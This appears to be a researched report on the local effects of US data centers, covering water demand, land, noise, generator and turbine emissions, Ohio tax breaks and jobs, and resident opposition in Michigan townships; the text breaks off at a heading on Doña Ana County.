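Google plans a data center campus in Botetourt County, near Roanoke, Virginia. The first phase will need no more than 2 million gallons of water a day, according to the Western Virginia Water Authority's *Proposed Data Center in Botetourt County*. Virginia Business reports that the signed agreement allows for as many as 8 million if the campus grows. The water would initially come from the Carvins Cove reservoir, whose treatment plant produces 10 to 12 million gallons a day and can treat 24 million.

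| Millions of gallons a day | First phase | Full campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's maximum | 2 | 8 |
| Plant's current production | 10–12 | 10–12 |
| Total | 12–14 | 18–20 |
| Share of plant's capacity | 50–58% | 75–83% |

The plant could therefore treat enough water even on Google's busiest day. In Government Technology's *Botetourt County, Va., Data Center Plan Raises Water Questions*, the authority's director, Mike McEvoy, put its capacity even higher, at 28 million gallons, and said the authority could serve the project "without really any strain on our system".

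But this comparison doesn't account for the region's other customers also using more water in hot weather, which may leave less spare capacity when Google needs it. It also doesn't account for how much water a reservoir can provide in a long drought, which is different from a treatment plant's capacity. Carvins Cove holds about 6.4 billion gallons when full. If no water flowed in, it would last about 530 days at 12 million gallons a day and 320 days at 20 million. Google would rarely need its maximum, so the difference would be smaller. If its peak were six times its average, which is common at such sites, the full campus would average about 1.3 million gallons a day.

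The full campus would still need a lot of water. According to a county record quoted by Han and colleagues, the expansion of a Virginia data center "will limit the water supply available" to the surrounding area and impair other development. The record gives the same figures of 2 and 8 million gallons. The Western Virginia Water Authority has agreed with the county to look for new sources. It had expected to need one by 2060 even without Google, and McEvoy said work would have had to start in 2040. Under the draft agreement, the county would pay the whole cost of a new supply up to $100 million and part of the cost up to $300 million. Google would pay to bring water to its site and face the same drought restrictions as everyone else.

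Residents had trouble getting these numbers from officials. In August 2025 the county gave The Roanoke Times a copy of the draft agreement with the water figures blacked out, although another news outlet had already reported them. The Fincastle Herald reported that the authority released its agreements in connection with a court hearing over public records requests.

### Is there a water shortage?

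The blogger Andy Masley is the best-known critic of alarm about data centers' water use. In *The AI water issue is fake*, he argues that the numbers don't support the alarm. He estimates that data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the freshwater the country consumes (quoted in Willison 2025). ITIF, using Berkeley Lab's higher figure for power plants, still gets less than 1%.

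They are right about the national total, even counting indirect use. ITIF is also right that engineers can build data centers that need very little water. Nvidia's newest Rubin systems can run with coolant as warm as 113°F, which lets dry coolers work even in warm climates.

Cooley and Shimabuku accept that the national share is small but emphasize where the water comes from. They cite a study that found nearly a third of American data centers are in areas of high or extremely high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply. A Bloomberg analysis found that two-thirds of those built or in development since 2022 are in high-stress areas. These figures don't measure water use, and a dry-cooled data center in Arizona may use less water than an evaporatively cooled one in Ohio. But they do show that developers have not been deterred by water shortages.

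Summer peaks in water use are a problem even in places with plenty of rain, because a town has to build its pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year. Data centers' peak daily use is typically 3 to 10 times their average, compared with about 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers as a group. At one planned site in Wisconsin, the company requested 700,000 gallons a day but expects to average about 23,000. Its annual use would be small by national standards, but the town must be able to supply about 30 times the average when the company needs it.

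Many towns don't have enough spare water capacity for a large data center. A data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak. In a 2006 federal survey, the latest of its kind, the average water system serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". The county expected upgrades for industrial demand and other growth to raise water rates by 33% over two years unless it found outside money. Companies often pay for such upgrades, and one has promised up to $400 million for them in Louisiana.

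Both sides use comparisons that can mislead. Industry representatives cite a 2024 Virginia study to argue that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute found that 91% of the 65 data centers in their sample withdrew more than the average large office building, and the median one withdrew 6.7 times as much. Their sample covers sites worldwide that Google and Microsoft disclosed or a journal article listed, and they assume all of them are large. Both results can be true because Virginia has many data centers that rely mainly on air cooling. The Pacific Institute's comparison is more relevant to a new hyperscale campus with evaporative cooling, and the Virginia study's is more relevant to a dry-cooled building.

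Comparisons with hamburgers and golf courses have a different flaw, which is that they set the treated water a data center takes from a town's pipes against totals that include water from other sources. A hamburger's water footprint includes rain that fell on the cattle's feed, and golf courses get only about a tenth or less of their water from drinking supplies. The comparisons therefore make data centers look better than they should.

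The disagreement is narrower than Masley's title suggests. He accepts that data centers need careful planning, and ITIF accepts that some dry regions have water shortages. ITIF and the Pacific Institute both want operators to disclose more about each site. Of the figures companies rarely publish, peak daily water use would be the most useful. Most companies report annual totals, often for all their data centers combined.

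Ohio is not a dry state, so the main question there is whether a town has enough spare water capacity in a heat wave. ITIF notes that in Ohio's part of the Lake Erie watershed, a new withdrawal above 1 million gallons a day needs a permit, and the applicant must show that the withdrawal would do no significant harm.

### Land and house prices

Google's Botetourt campus covers 312 acres. Virginia Business reported that the company first planned three buildings with a total of about 921,000 square feet (21 acres) of floor space. Even at one story each, they would cover only 7% of the land. On such a campus, much of the remaining land is taken up by roads, electrical equipment, drainage ponds and strips of open land separating the buildings from neighbors, and companies often keep some for expansion. The Stratos project in Utah, at 40,000 acres, would be about 128 times as large as the Botetourt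 campus.

The Botetourt site is in an industrial park, but Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew analysis that found more than two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas. This shift helps explain why pressure to give up public land or farmland ranked second among the worries Blue Rose tested.

Data centers threaten a small share of the country's farmland. If all of the roughly 3,000 proposed data centers took 312 acres of farmland each, they would use about 940,000 of the country's 880 million acres, or 0.1%. That is almost certainly an overestimate, since many would be smaller or be built on land that isn't farmed. As with water, residents care more about the local share than the national one. Several campuses in one county could take much of its best flat land, which is unlikely to return to farming.

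Homeowners also worry about property values, which Gallup counted among quality-of-life concerns. Researchers can study this by comparing sale prices at different distances from a data center, adjusting for each home's size, age and other features. But developers choose sites for reasons that can also affect house prices, which makes the data center's effect hard to isolate. Homes near a data center might be expensive because they are in a booming suburb with good roads and many technology jobs, even if the data center lowers their value. Homes in a declining industrial area might have been cheap long before anyone proposed a data center there.

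A better design follows prices over time. Suppose homes within a mile of a new data center rise in price by 5% over three years, while similar homes farther away rise by 9%. The estimated effect is a loss of four percentage points, assuming that prices in both groups would otherwise have risen at the same rate. Researchers should measure prices from before the company announces the project, because buyers may react years before it opens. They also need to separate homes from land that a developer might buy. A farmer with 300 acres near a power line could profit greatly from the same project that lowers the price of the house across the road. For these reasons, a result from the suburbs of Northern Virginia may not apply to rural Ohio.

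### Noise

Most of the steady noise from a data center comes from fans and cooling equipment. Backup generators add noise during tests and power cuts, and on-site power plants can add more all day. Virginia's legislative analysts found in 2024 that about a third of the state's data centers were near residential areas.

Local noise limits are usually set in A-weighted decibels (dBA). An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, and most people hear it as roughly twice as loud. Sound from a single machine in the open falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cooling unit that produces 75 dBA at 50 feet would therefore produce about 57 dBA at 400 feet and 51 dBA at 800 feet. Under a limit of 55 dBA, a common daytime limit for residential areas, the unit would be too loud for a house 400 feet away but acceptable for one 800 feet away. A data center campus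 has many machines, as well as walls and hills that block sound, so engineers have to model or measure each site.

A data center can comply with such a limit and still disturb people, partly because it runs all night. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identified 55 decibels as the average outdoor noise level that protects residents from annoyance and interference with their activities. The average counts noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as 10 decibels louder than it is. A constant 55 dBA hum therefore averages about 61 decibels, and it would have to drop below 49 dBA to meet the EPA's level.

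The other reason is that A-weighting lowers the measured level of low-pitched sound, to which human ears are less sensitive. A 70-decibel hum at 100 hertz registers as about 51 dBA. Low sounds pass through walls more easily than high ones, so a resident may hear the hum indoors at night even though an inspector at the property line finds no violation. A fair test of a complaint would include nighttime readings and a separate measurement of low frequencies.

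### Diesel generators

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. Operators commonly install twice the backup capacity they need, according to Han and colleagues. On that basis, a 100-megawatt data center might have 200 megawatts of generators, or about 67 engines of 3 megawatts each. Diesel engines emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

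Federal rules generally allow emergency generators to run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, about 1% of the time, with no limit in an emergency. These engines are usually off, so their annual emissions are fairly low for their size. People living nearby may still breathe a lot of exhaust for a few hours if an operator tests many engines together or the power fails on a still day. Where data centers cluster, a regional blackout could start hundreds of engines at once.

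### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Gas turbines are a bigger concern when a data center uses them as its main power supply, because they may run all year. Companies install them to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The most prominent dispute involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and powered it partly with turbines that had no air permit. xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

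xAI then installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second project, Colossus 2. In Simon (2026), *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, the news organization Floodlight presented aerial images as proof that xAI was continuing to defy EPA rules. Such images can establish that turbines are running, but not how much they emit.

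On 14 April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi conference filed a lawsuit alleging that xAI and a subsidiary built and operated 27 turbines in Southaven without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, allows private groups to bring such cases when regulators haven't. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reported that xAI added more turbines while the suit was pending.

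The Trump administration asked the court to let it join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss the suit, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. Earthjustice welcomed the decision in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) and called citizen suits an essential backstop. By 1 November the court had also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*; Chen, 2026, *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*). These rulings let the case continue but do not establish that xAI broke the law.

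Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged annual emissions as more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The Clean Air Act generally treats a plant as a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a common pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, or 10 tons of a single hazardous one such as formaldehyde. If the alleged figures are even roughly correct, the Southaven site is a large industrial source that would ordinarily need a permit before construction, and the legal dispute is mainly about whether its turbines were exempt.

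However, annual tonnage is not enough to determine how much pollution residents breathe, which also depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks, the distance to homes and pollution from other sources. Regulators can estimate residents' exposure with a computer model or measure it with monitors near homes, ideally before and after the turbines start. Without such data, the tonnage is good evidence that regulators should have looked closely at the plant, but only weak evidence that its pollution caused any one person's illness.

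### Project Jupiter's power plant

In New Mexico, the argument is about a gas-fired power plant that is not yet running. The plant is for Project Jupiter, a hyperscale data center in Santa Teresa, near the Texas and Mexican borders, with ties to Oracle and OpenAI. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's. A gas-fired plant emits roughly 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so this total corresponds to about 2.6 gigawatts running constantly. Emissions would be lower if the plant ran below full power.

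The developers plan to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. Fuel cells usually emit much less nitrogen oxide than turbines, but they still release carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas. The 10.1 million tons therefore measure the project's effect on the climate, and nearby residents need separate figures for the pollutants that affect their lungs.

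Those figures changed during the review. In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed a doubling of some estimated pollutant concentrations in recent modeling. Whether a doubling matters depends on the starting point. An increase from 10% to 20% of a legal limit would still be well below it, while one from 60% to 120% would normally prevent approval. The total also has to include existing air pollution from other sources.

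Project Jupiter's air quality permit has moved slowly. KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reported that the court rejected two challenges to the project in September and allowed permitting to resume. By the end of October, neither the state's Environment Department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision about the timetable, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic. The developers, who had not previously wanted a delay, then joined the state in asking to postpone the public hearing. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (2026) reported the request on 5 November, when the buildings already standing on the site still had no power.

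## Jobs, tax breaks and who benefits

The NRSC told companies to explain "who benefits, who pays". Companies usually cite jobs and tax revenue. The benefits are real, but a large share of the jobs are in construction, and states and towns give up much of the tax revenue to attract the projects.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

A data center needs many workers during construction but few once it opens. Virginia's legislative analysts found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 full-time workers afterwards. *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?*, a 2025 policy brief from the University of Michigan, also concludes that data centers bring few long-term jobs.

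In Ohio, Amazon pledged 1,058 jobs in return for its state tax break, but the other facilities with such deals pledged about 30 each on average, according to state records obtained by Signal Ohio.

Although each construction job is temporary, an electrician in a region with dozens of projects can move from one to the next for years, which is why the building trades unions support the industry. But those jobs depend on companies continuing to build.

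The highest job counts come from studies that the industry or its allies paid for. A report for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce counted about 17,300 permanent operations jobs and 19,400 construction jobs in 2024, according to Signal Ohio. That is about 97 permanent jobs for each of the 179 data centers in the report, three times the average pledge, though the report and the pledges may cover different sites and kinds of worker. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Signal Ohio that data centers "support" more than 106,000 jobs in the state. Such figures normally include jobs at suppliers and at the restaurants and shops where workers spend their wages. Economists estimate these extra jobs with a model, and the estimate is too high if many of the workers would otherwise have worked elsewhere in Ohio.

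The best check would be to compare the jobs promised at each site with the jobs there a few years later. In Ohio, companies with an exemption must report their employment to the state every year, but the information they submit is not a public record under *Section 122.175* of the Ohio Revised Code. Outsiders therefore mostly see promises for individual sites and estimates for the whole industry.

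### How Ohio's sales tax exemption works

An Ohio business that buys $1 billion of servers would ordinarily owe 5.75% in state sales tax, or $57.5 million, plus local sales tax. A data center with a full exemption owes neither. The exemption also covers building materials, cooling systems and power equipment. Operators replace servers every few years and benefit from the exemption each time. The agreements with Google, Meta and Amazon last 40 years.

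Ohio adopted the exemption in 2011 and revised it in 2013 and 2017, according to the Ohio Department of Taxation's *Tax Expenditure Report*. To qualify, a project must now invest at least $100 million within three years and have an annual payroll of at least $1.5 million. The law sets no minimum number of jobs, so 14 workers earning an average of $110,000 would meet the payroll requirement.

The exemption turned out to cost far more than the state had forecast:

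| Ohio sales tax, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State forecast (fiscal year) | 130.4 | 135.8 |
| State tax forgone | 554.9 | 1,568.7 |
| Local tax forgone | 166.8 | 446 |
| State and local total | 721.7 | 2,014.7 |

The forecasts cover fiscal years and only the state's general fund, unlike the later figures, but those differences cannot explain a gap of more than tenfold in 2025. A tax department spokesperson told CBS News that both the industry and its use of the exemption had grown significantly since the department published the forecast in November 2024. If the purchases were fully exempt, the 2025 figure implies that about $27 billion of them went untaxed. News 5 Cleveland reported that the exemption is now Ohio's second-largest sales tax break, after one for manufacturers.

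Legislators relied on the low forecast when they voted in 2025 to end the exemption, partly to pay for an income tax cut, according to Bloomberg Government. Governor DeWine vetoed the repeal. In May 2026, after the real cost came out, he paused new exemptions. A bill to shrink future exemptions failed in June because House Republicans wanted to eliminate them, Signal Ohio reported. The bill would not have changed existing agreements.

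Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes business subsidies, reported in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to data center tax exemptions. Texas had raised its estimate of the 2025 cost of its exemption from $130 million to $1 billion in under two years. Thirty-eight states have a sales tax break for data centers, and Virginia's costs about $1.6 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026).

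When a state exempts a purchase from tax, local governments may lose their share of the revenue without having agreed to the exemption. Accounting rules require many of them to disclose such losses, but a study described in Tega Cay Sun's *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) found that local governments in states like South Carolina weren't doing so.

### The $2.5 billion in the advertisements

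MPR News reported that advertisements by Sherrod Brown's supporters accused Husted of "giving corporations over $2.5 billion in out of control tax breaks". The figure probably comes from the Chamber of Commerce report, which found that data centers in Ohio received $2.5 billion in state and local tax incentives between 2017 and 2024.

The number is a reasonable total for the industry, but it is now out of date. Adding the sales tax that Ohio and its local governments gave up in 2025 would raise it to about $4.5 billion, if the two counting methods are compatible.

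The claim that Husted gave the $2.5 billion overstates his role. The total includes property tax breaks, which local governments grant, and starts two years before he became lieutenant governor in 2019. In a Statehouse News Bureau interview carried by WYSU, Brown said that Husted had "pushed the legislature" to provide the subsidies, but legislators created the main exemption in 2011. *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* puts the tax breaks that Husted backed for past projects at "tens of millions of dollars". He promoted the industry and once fiercely defended the exemption, so he shares responsibility for the policy, but the evidence does not show that he is responsible for the whole amount.

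### The subsidy per permanent job

The state's records give both an estimated tax break and a job pledge for Amazon, though they cover the company's Ohio data centers together, not one building. The calculation is simple:

$600 million ÷ 1,058 jobs ≈ $567,000 per job

The subsidy averages about $14,200 per job per year over the 40-year agreement. Under Ohio's 2024 rates, a worker with $110,000 of taxable income would owe about $2,700 a year in state income tax, which would recover about a fifth of the subsidy.

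Most other projects receive a larger subsidy per job because their developers pledge so few jobs. Cologix, which rents space to other companies, has exemptions worth $93 million for two facilities. If each facility creates the average 30 jobs, the subsidy is about $1.6 million per job.

These figures are probably too low. The state estimated that all its agreements together would cost $2.3 billion over their full terms, but the exemption cost $1.57 billion in 2025 alone. The tax break has no cap, so it grows whenever a company buys more equipment than it first planned. The Amazon figure also leaves out local sales tax, property tax breaks and a separate job creation credit.

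Subsidy per job is still an incomplete measure because it leaves out construction work and the other taxes a data center pays. It also counts the forgone tax as money the state would otherwise have collected, which is the main point in dispute.

### Would the companies have come anyway?

The Chamber's researchers claim that ending Ohio's exemption would reduce total tax collections by $500 million over five years because developers would go elsewhere. The Department of Taxation's figures don't contradict this, because they measure revenue forgone. The department warns that repeal would generally bring in less than that, since people change their behavior when a tax applies to them.

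Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that behavior. Let *s* be the share of investment that would come to Ohio without any tax breaks. Ending the breaks gains the forgone tax on that share and loses the other taxes that the rest would have paid. The Chamber's report puts the breaks at $2.5 billion and the taxes paid at $5.2 billion for 2017 to 2024. On those figures, ending the breaks raises revenue if:

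*s* × 2.5 > (1 − *s*) × 5.2

This is true when *s* is above about 68%. Someone who thinks 80% of the projects would have come anyway should favor repeal on revenue grounds, and someone who thinks 40% would have come should oppose it. The calculation leaves out public spending on roads and services for the data centers and higher electricity bills for other customers.

The case for repeal has probably grown stronger since then. The Data Center Coalition says the industry paid $1.1 billion in state and local taxes in 2024, when its sales tax break was worth $722 million. The break nearly tripled in 2025. For the break-even share to stay the same, the taxes paid would also have had to nearly triple, to about $3 billion. That seems unlikely, because a company can fill a building with far more expensive chips without hiring many more people or paying more property tax.

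Nobody can directly observe how much of the investment depends on the exemption. Ohio's law requires officials to find that the exemption is a "major factor" in a company's decision, but a company that wants the exemption has an incentive to say it is. Virginia's legislative analysts, who have no such incentive, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by exempted companies would not have come to the state without the exemption. If the same were true of Ohio, repealing the exemption would lose the state money.

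Good Jobs First and the industry can both be partly right. A state that ends its exemption while dozens of others keep theirs may well lose projects to them, so the industry's defense is strongest as advice to a single state acting alone. Good Jobs First's criticism is strongest as a case against this competition between states. If every state ended its exemption, companies would still need somewhere to put their servers, and states would recover most of the revenue.

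### Local property taxes and the Loudoun example

A property tax abatement lets a company pay less tax on a new building for a fixed period. For example, a company that would owe $4 million a year pays $1 million with a 75% abatement, which Signal Ohio describes as usual for data centers in the state. The local government collects the full amount only after the abatement ends, usually 15 to 30 years later. In New Albany, the center of Ohio's industry, all 17 data centers have abatements of 65% to 100% for 15 years. Ohio has no statewide total for the lost tax revenue.

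Even with a large tax break, a data center can bring in more tax revenue than the farmland it replaced, and it adds no children to local schools. Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, is the industry's best example of this benefit. Data centers provide roughly a third of the county's revenue, and the county says it collects about $26 from them for every dollar it spends on services for them. The money has helped Loudoun cut its tax rate on homes.

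Ohio towns can't expect the same result. Much of Loudoun's money comes from a yearly tax on the computers inside the buildings, which are worth far more than the buildings. Ohio phased out its property tax on most business equipment in the 2000s, so its towns can tax only the land and the building, and they usually abate most of the tax on the building. Loudoun's revenue also comes partly at the expense of the rest of Virginia, because the state gives up sales tax on the equipment that the county taxes.

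### The campus in Pike County

SB Energy's Ohio campus, which OpenAI and Nvidia joined on 17 August, is a very large test of these promises. It will occupy part of a former federal uranium enrichment site near Piketon and private land around it. The companies' statements put the campus in Pike County, in southern Ohio, with a 20-year lease, while Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) placed it in central Ohio with a 10-year lease.

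OpenAI (2026) expects 35,000 construction jobs during a six-year buildout through 2032, and 2,500 long-term operating jobs. In their joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) and SB Energy promise only "tens of thousands" of jobs and do not separate construction jobs from operating jobs. OpenAI does not say whether 35,000 is the peak workforce, the number of people who will work there at some point, or a total of job-years, in which one person working for six years counts as six. If it is job-years, the average workforce would be about 5,800. In any of these cases, many of the workers would have to come from outside Pike County, which has about 27,000 residents.

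The 2,500 permanent jobs would matter a great deal in such a small county, especially at the average salary of about $110,000 given in the summary of proposed terms (Pike County, 2026). But there would be few jobs for a project of this size, about one for every 3 megawatts of computing capacity.

County commissioners approved the terms on 18 November, hours after negotiators finished them, as Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, reported. The terms are not binding. WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) puts the total for the community at about $3 billion to $4 billion, nearly all of it from three sources:

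| Payment | Amount | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In place of property tax | $1.5 billion | All 17 planned buildings go up |
| Upfront payments | $300 million | Exemption on construction materials; financing for the first, third and fifth buildings |
| Local sales tax guarantee | $1.5–2.25 billion | Still under negotiation |

Once the parties sign a final agreement, SB Energy would owe $120 million of the first item by September 2029, even if no building is operating. That is less than 4% of the total, and most of the rest depends on how much the company builds.

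The payments also replace property taxes, so they are not all gain. In return for the $1.5 billion, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. The yearly payment is about $5.4 million per building. If the ordinary tax were 2% of a building's value, that would equal the full tax on a building worth $270 million. For a more valuable building, the county would receive less than the ordinary tax.

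The largest subsidy could be Ohio's sales tax exemption. The proposed terms allow for the possibility that the company will obtain it despite DeWine's pause. If the computing equipment cost $30 billion per gigawatt, in line with industry estimates, the first set for all 8 gigawatts would cost $240 billion. A full exemption would be worth $13.8 billion in state tax, or about $5.5 million per permanent job. Ohio would not collect that tax if the company built elsewhere. The project's launch is not evidence that SB Energy would build without the exemption, because work was under way before DeWine's pause. Salley dates the groundbreaking to March 2026.

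OpenAI has promised to publish a report on local hiring every year. It expects the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the planned capacity, in 2028, so it will be years before anyone can compare the number of permanent jobs with the 2,500 figure.

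## How communities fought projects

Pike County commissioners approved the terms for SB Energy's campus hours after negotiators finished them, which gave residents almost no time to read them. Opponents of data centers in other states have made similar complaints. How early opponents learn of a project matters because a developer needs several approvals, and officials have much more freedom to refuse some than others.

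### Where residents can stop a project

In a letter introducing itself to a Michigan township, Microsoft (2026) described its projects as moving in a line from land acquisition to permitting to construction. The permitting stage covers several separate decisions. The details and the order vary by state, but they usually look something like this:

| Step | Who decides | Usual grounds for refusal |
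| --- | --- | --- |
| Land purchase | Owner and buyer | Residents have no say |
| Rezoning | Elected local board | Broad, though the owner may sue |
| Tax breaks | Elected local board or state | Broad |
| Site plan | Planning commission | The plan breaks a local rule |
| Power contract | Utility, often with a state regulator | Cost or reliability |
| Air and water permits | Usually a state agency | The project would exceed legal limits |

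A developer needs a rezoning when local rules reserve the land for something else, often farming. Opponents have the most power at this stage, because an elected board can refuse if it thinks the project is wrong for the community. If the board approves, voters can sometimes overturn the decision. Michigan law lets township residents petition for a referendum on a rezoning, and Planet Detroit (2026) reported that Augusta Township would vote in the August primary on rezoning land for a $1 billion data center.

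Residents usually can't stop a project at the site plan stage, because the planning commission only checks the drawings against the rules and must approve a plan that meets them. *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* (Smotrich-Barr, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the commission in Van Buren Township approved a 282-acre Google campus despite strong opposition from residents. The vote cleared the last major permitting hurdle for the 1-gigawatt project, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026).

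Even a rezoning is not entirely up to the board. Michigan law forbids "exclusionary zoning", which means completely banning a lawful land use despite a demonstrated need for it and a suitable site. A cautious town may therefore allow data centers under strict conditions, and residents may think it is inviting them in. Elaine Ferris, a council member in Mason for 18 years, faced a recall vote in November over an ordinance that Ferris said was meant to protect the city. Ferris told Bridge Michigan, "We have zero power to prevent this."

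### Lowell Township, Michigan

In late 2025, the developer Franklin Partners asked Lowell Charter Township, southeast of Grand Rapids, Michigan, to rezone land in Covenant Business Park for a data center. It did not say which company would use it. The investment in the vacant 237-acre site would be $500 million to $1 billion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reveals itself as firm behind controversial Michigan data centre* (2026). Residents and business owners complained that the township was moving too fast when nobody had disclosed the company or how much energy the data center would need. The township postponed the rezoning hearing in December.

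Microsoft identified itself on 2 January 2026. It told the township that it had asked the seller to pause the rezoning and did not yet know what the project would look like. In March it held an open house with display boards about energy, water and jobs, on which it called rezoning the "first of many approvals needed".

Residents United for a Healthy Lowell, a local group, had been asking for a moratorium since January. In May the township board rejected a six-month moratorium, 5 to 2. The clerk, Monica Burtt, voted for it to allow time to write zoning rules, according to WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center* (2026). Trustee Andy Vander Ziel, who voted against it, told Michigan Public (2026) that the board should first bring in people who knew the subject. The board set up a committee of officials and private citizens to draft an ordinance.

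Microsoft's revised application would rezone several parcels and make data centers a permitted use throughout Lowell Township's light industrial district, according to WOOD Radio's *Lowell Township planners to consider Microsoft rezoning request* (2026). The second change could also help any other developer with land in the district.

In June, hundreds of people attended a planning commission meeting on the application. It lasted nearly six and a half hours and ended without a decision, according to FOX 17's *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting*. Microsoft presented a plan to build five data center buildings and a substation over about ten years, and said the campus would not raise neighbors' electricity costs. One resident, Nicole Ronda, said data center companies were coming to Michigan for its water, "despite what they say".

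Opponents also tried to recall local officials. *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances* (Meyer, 2026) reports that a county commission approved seven recall petitions against three board members on 16 June, which only allowed organizers to start collecting signatures. Bridge Michigan counted at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities who faced recall efforts over data centers, and apparently only Ferris, in Mason, reached the November ballot. Most of the other efforts failed over signatures or petition wording, so the low number is not evidence of how residents would have voted.

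Lowell's committee presented a draft ordinance of nearly 30 pages on 16 November, according to *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments* (Meyer, 2026). Six months after refusing a six-month pause, the board was still considering the rules a data center would have to meet.

### Saline Township, Michigan

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, voted against rezoning 250 acres of farmland for a data center. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus there for OpenAI and Oracle. Within days, Related Digital and the landowners sued the township, accusing it of exclusionary zoning, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

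The board settled instead of paying for a long court fight. Every member except the supervisor, Jim Marion, approved the deal, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. On 15 October it became a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. Planet Detroit (2025) lists $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund. The total of $14 million is about $6,100 per resident, but only 0.2% of the $7 billion the project was then expected to cost. Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* reported the developer's estimate that the township's annual property tax revenue would quadruple from about $754,000.

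Residents objected to the project and to how the board had approved it. At one meeting Josh Lebaron, who lives 500 yards from the site, criticized OpenAI's chief executive and the local utility, DTE, and predicted that the developer would break its water agreement. The Saline Post summed up the board's own view in a headline as "We Hate it Too" (*Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*). In December dozens of protesters in downtown Saline chanted "No secret deals" (Michigan Public, *Saline residents protest data center project, chant "no secret deals"*, 2025).

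Kathryn Haushalter, whose home is 256 yards from the site, asked a court to let her join the case and undo the settlement, alleging that the board had not voted on it in public. The township's attorney and clerk told Planet Detroit (2025) that the vote was public and that a clerical error in the records made it look otherwise. The Saline Post's report from the night of the vote partly supports them. It describes more than two hours of closed discussion about the settlement, followed by a public session in which an attorney explained the terms and the board voted.

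In February 2026 a judge refused to let Haushalter join the case. Haushalter's attorney told WXYZ (2026) that the hearing was only about the right to take part, not whether the board had broken the open meetings law. Planet Detroit reported that Haushalter and other residents had already filed a separate complaint in January.

Another dispute was about electricity. The campus would draw more than a gigawatt, about a quarter of DTE's current peak capacity, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). State regulators approved the power contracts, which DTE said would not raise other customers' rates. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, argued that the public versions were too heavily redacted to prove this.

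The opposition did not stop construction. By late April the developer had arranged financing for the project, which now cost $16 billion. In an announcement carried by Bank of America (2026), the developer said work on the first buildings was on schedule. 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats* reported that the township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in May over threats. An attempt to recall board members who had supported the settlement failed. Company and state leaders held a groundbreaking in early June. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, later used the site as the backdrop for a rally.

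The township's elected board voted against the data center, although Fortune (2026) reported that residents voted against it and construction began anyway. This matters because a developer can sue a board and bargain with it, and a township this small has little money for lawyers.

### Doña Ana County, New Mexico

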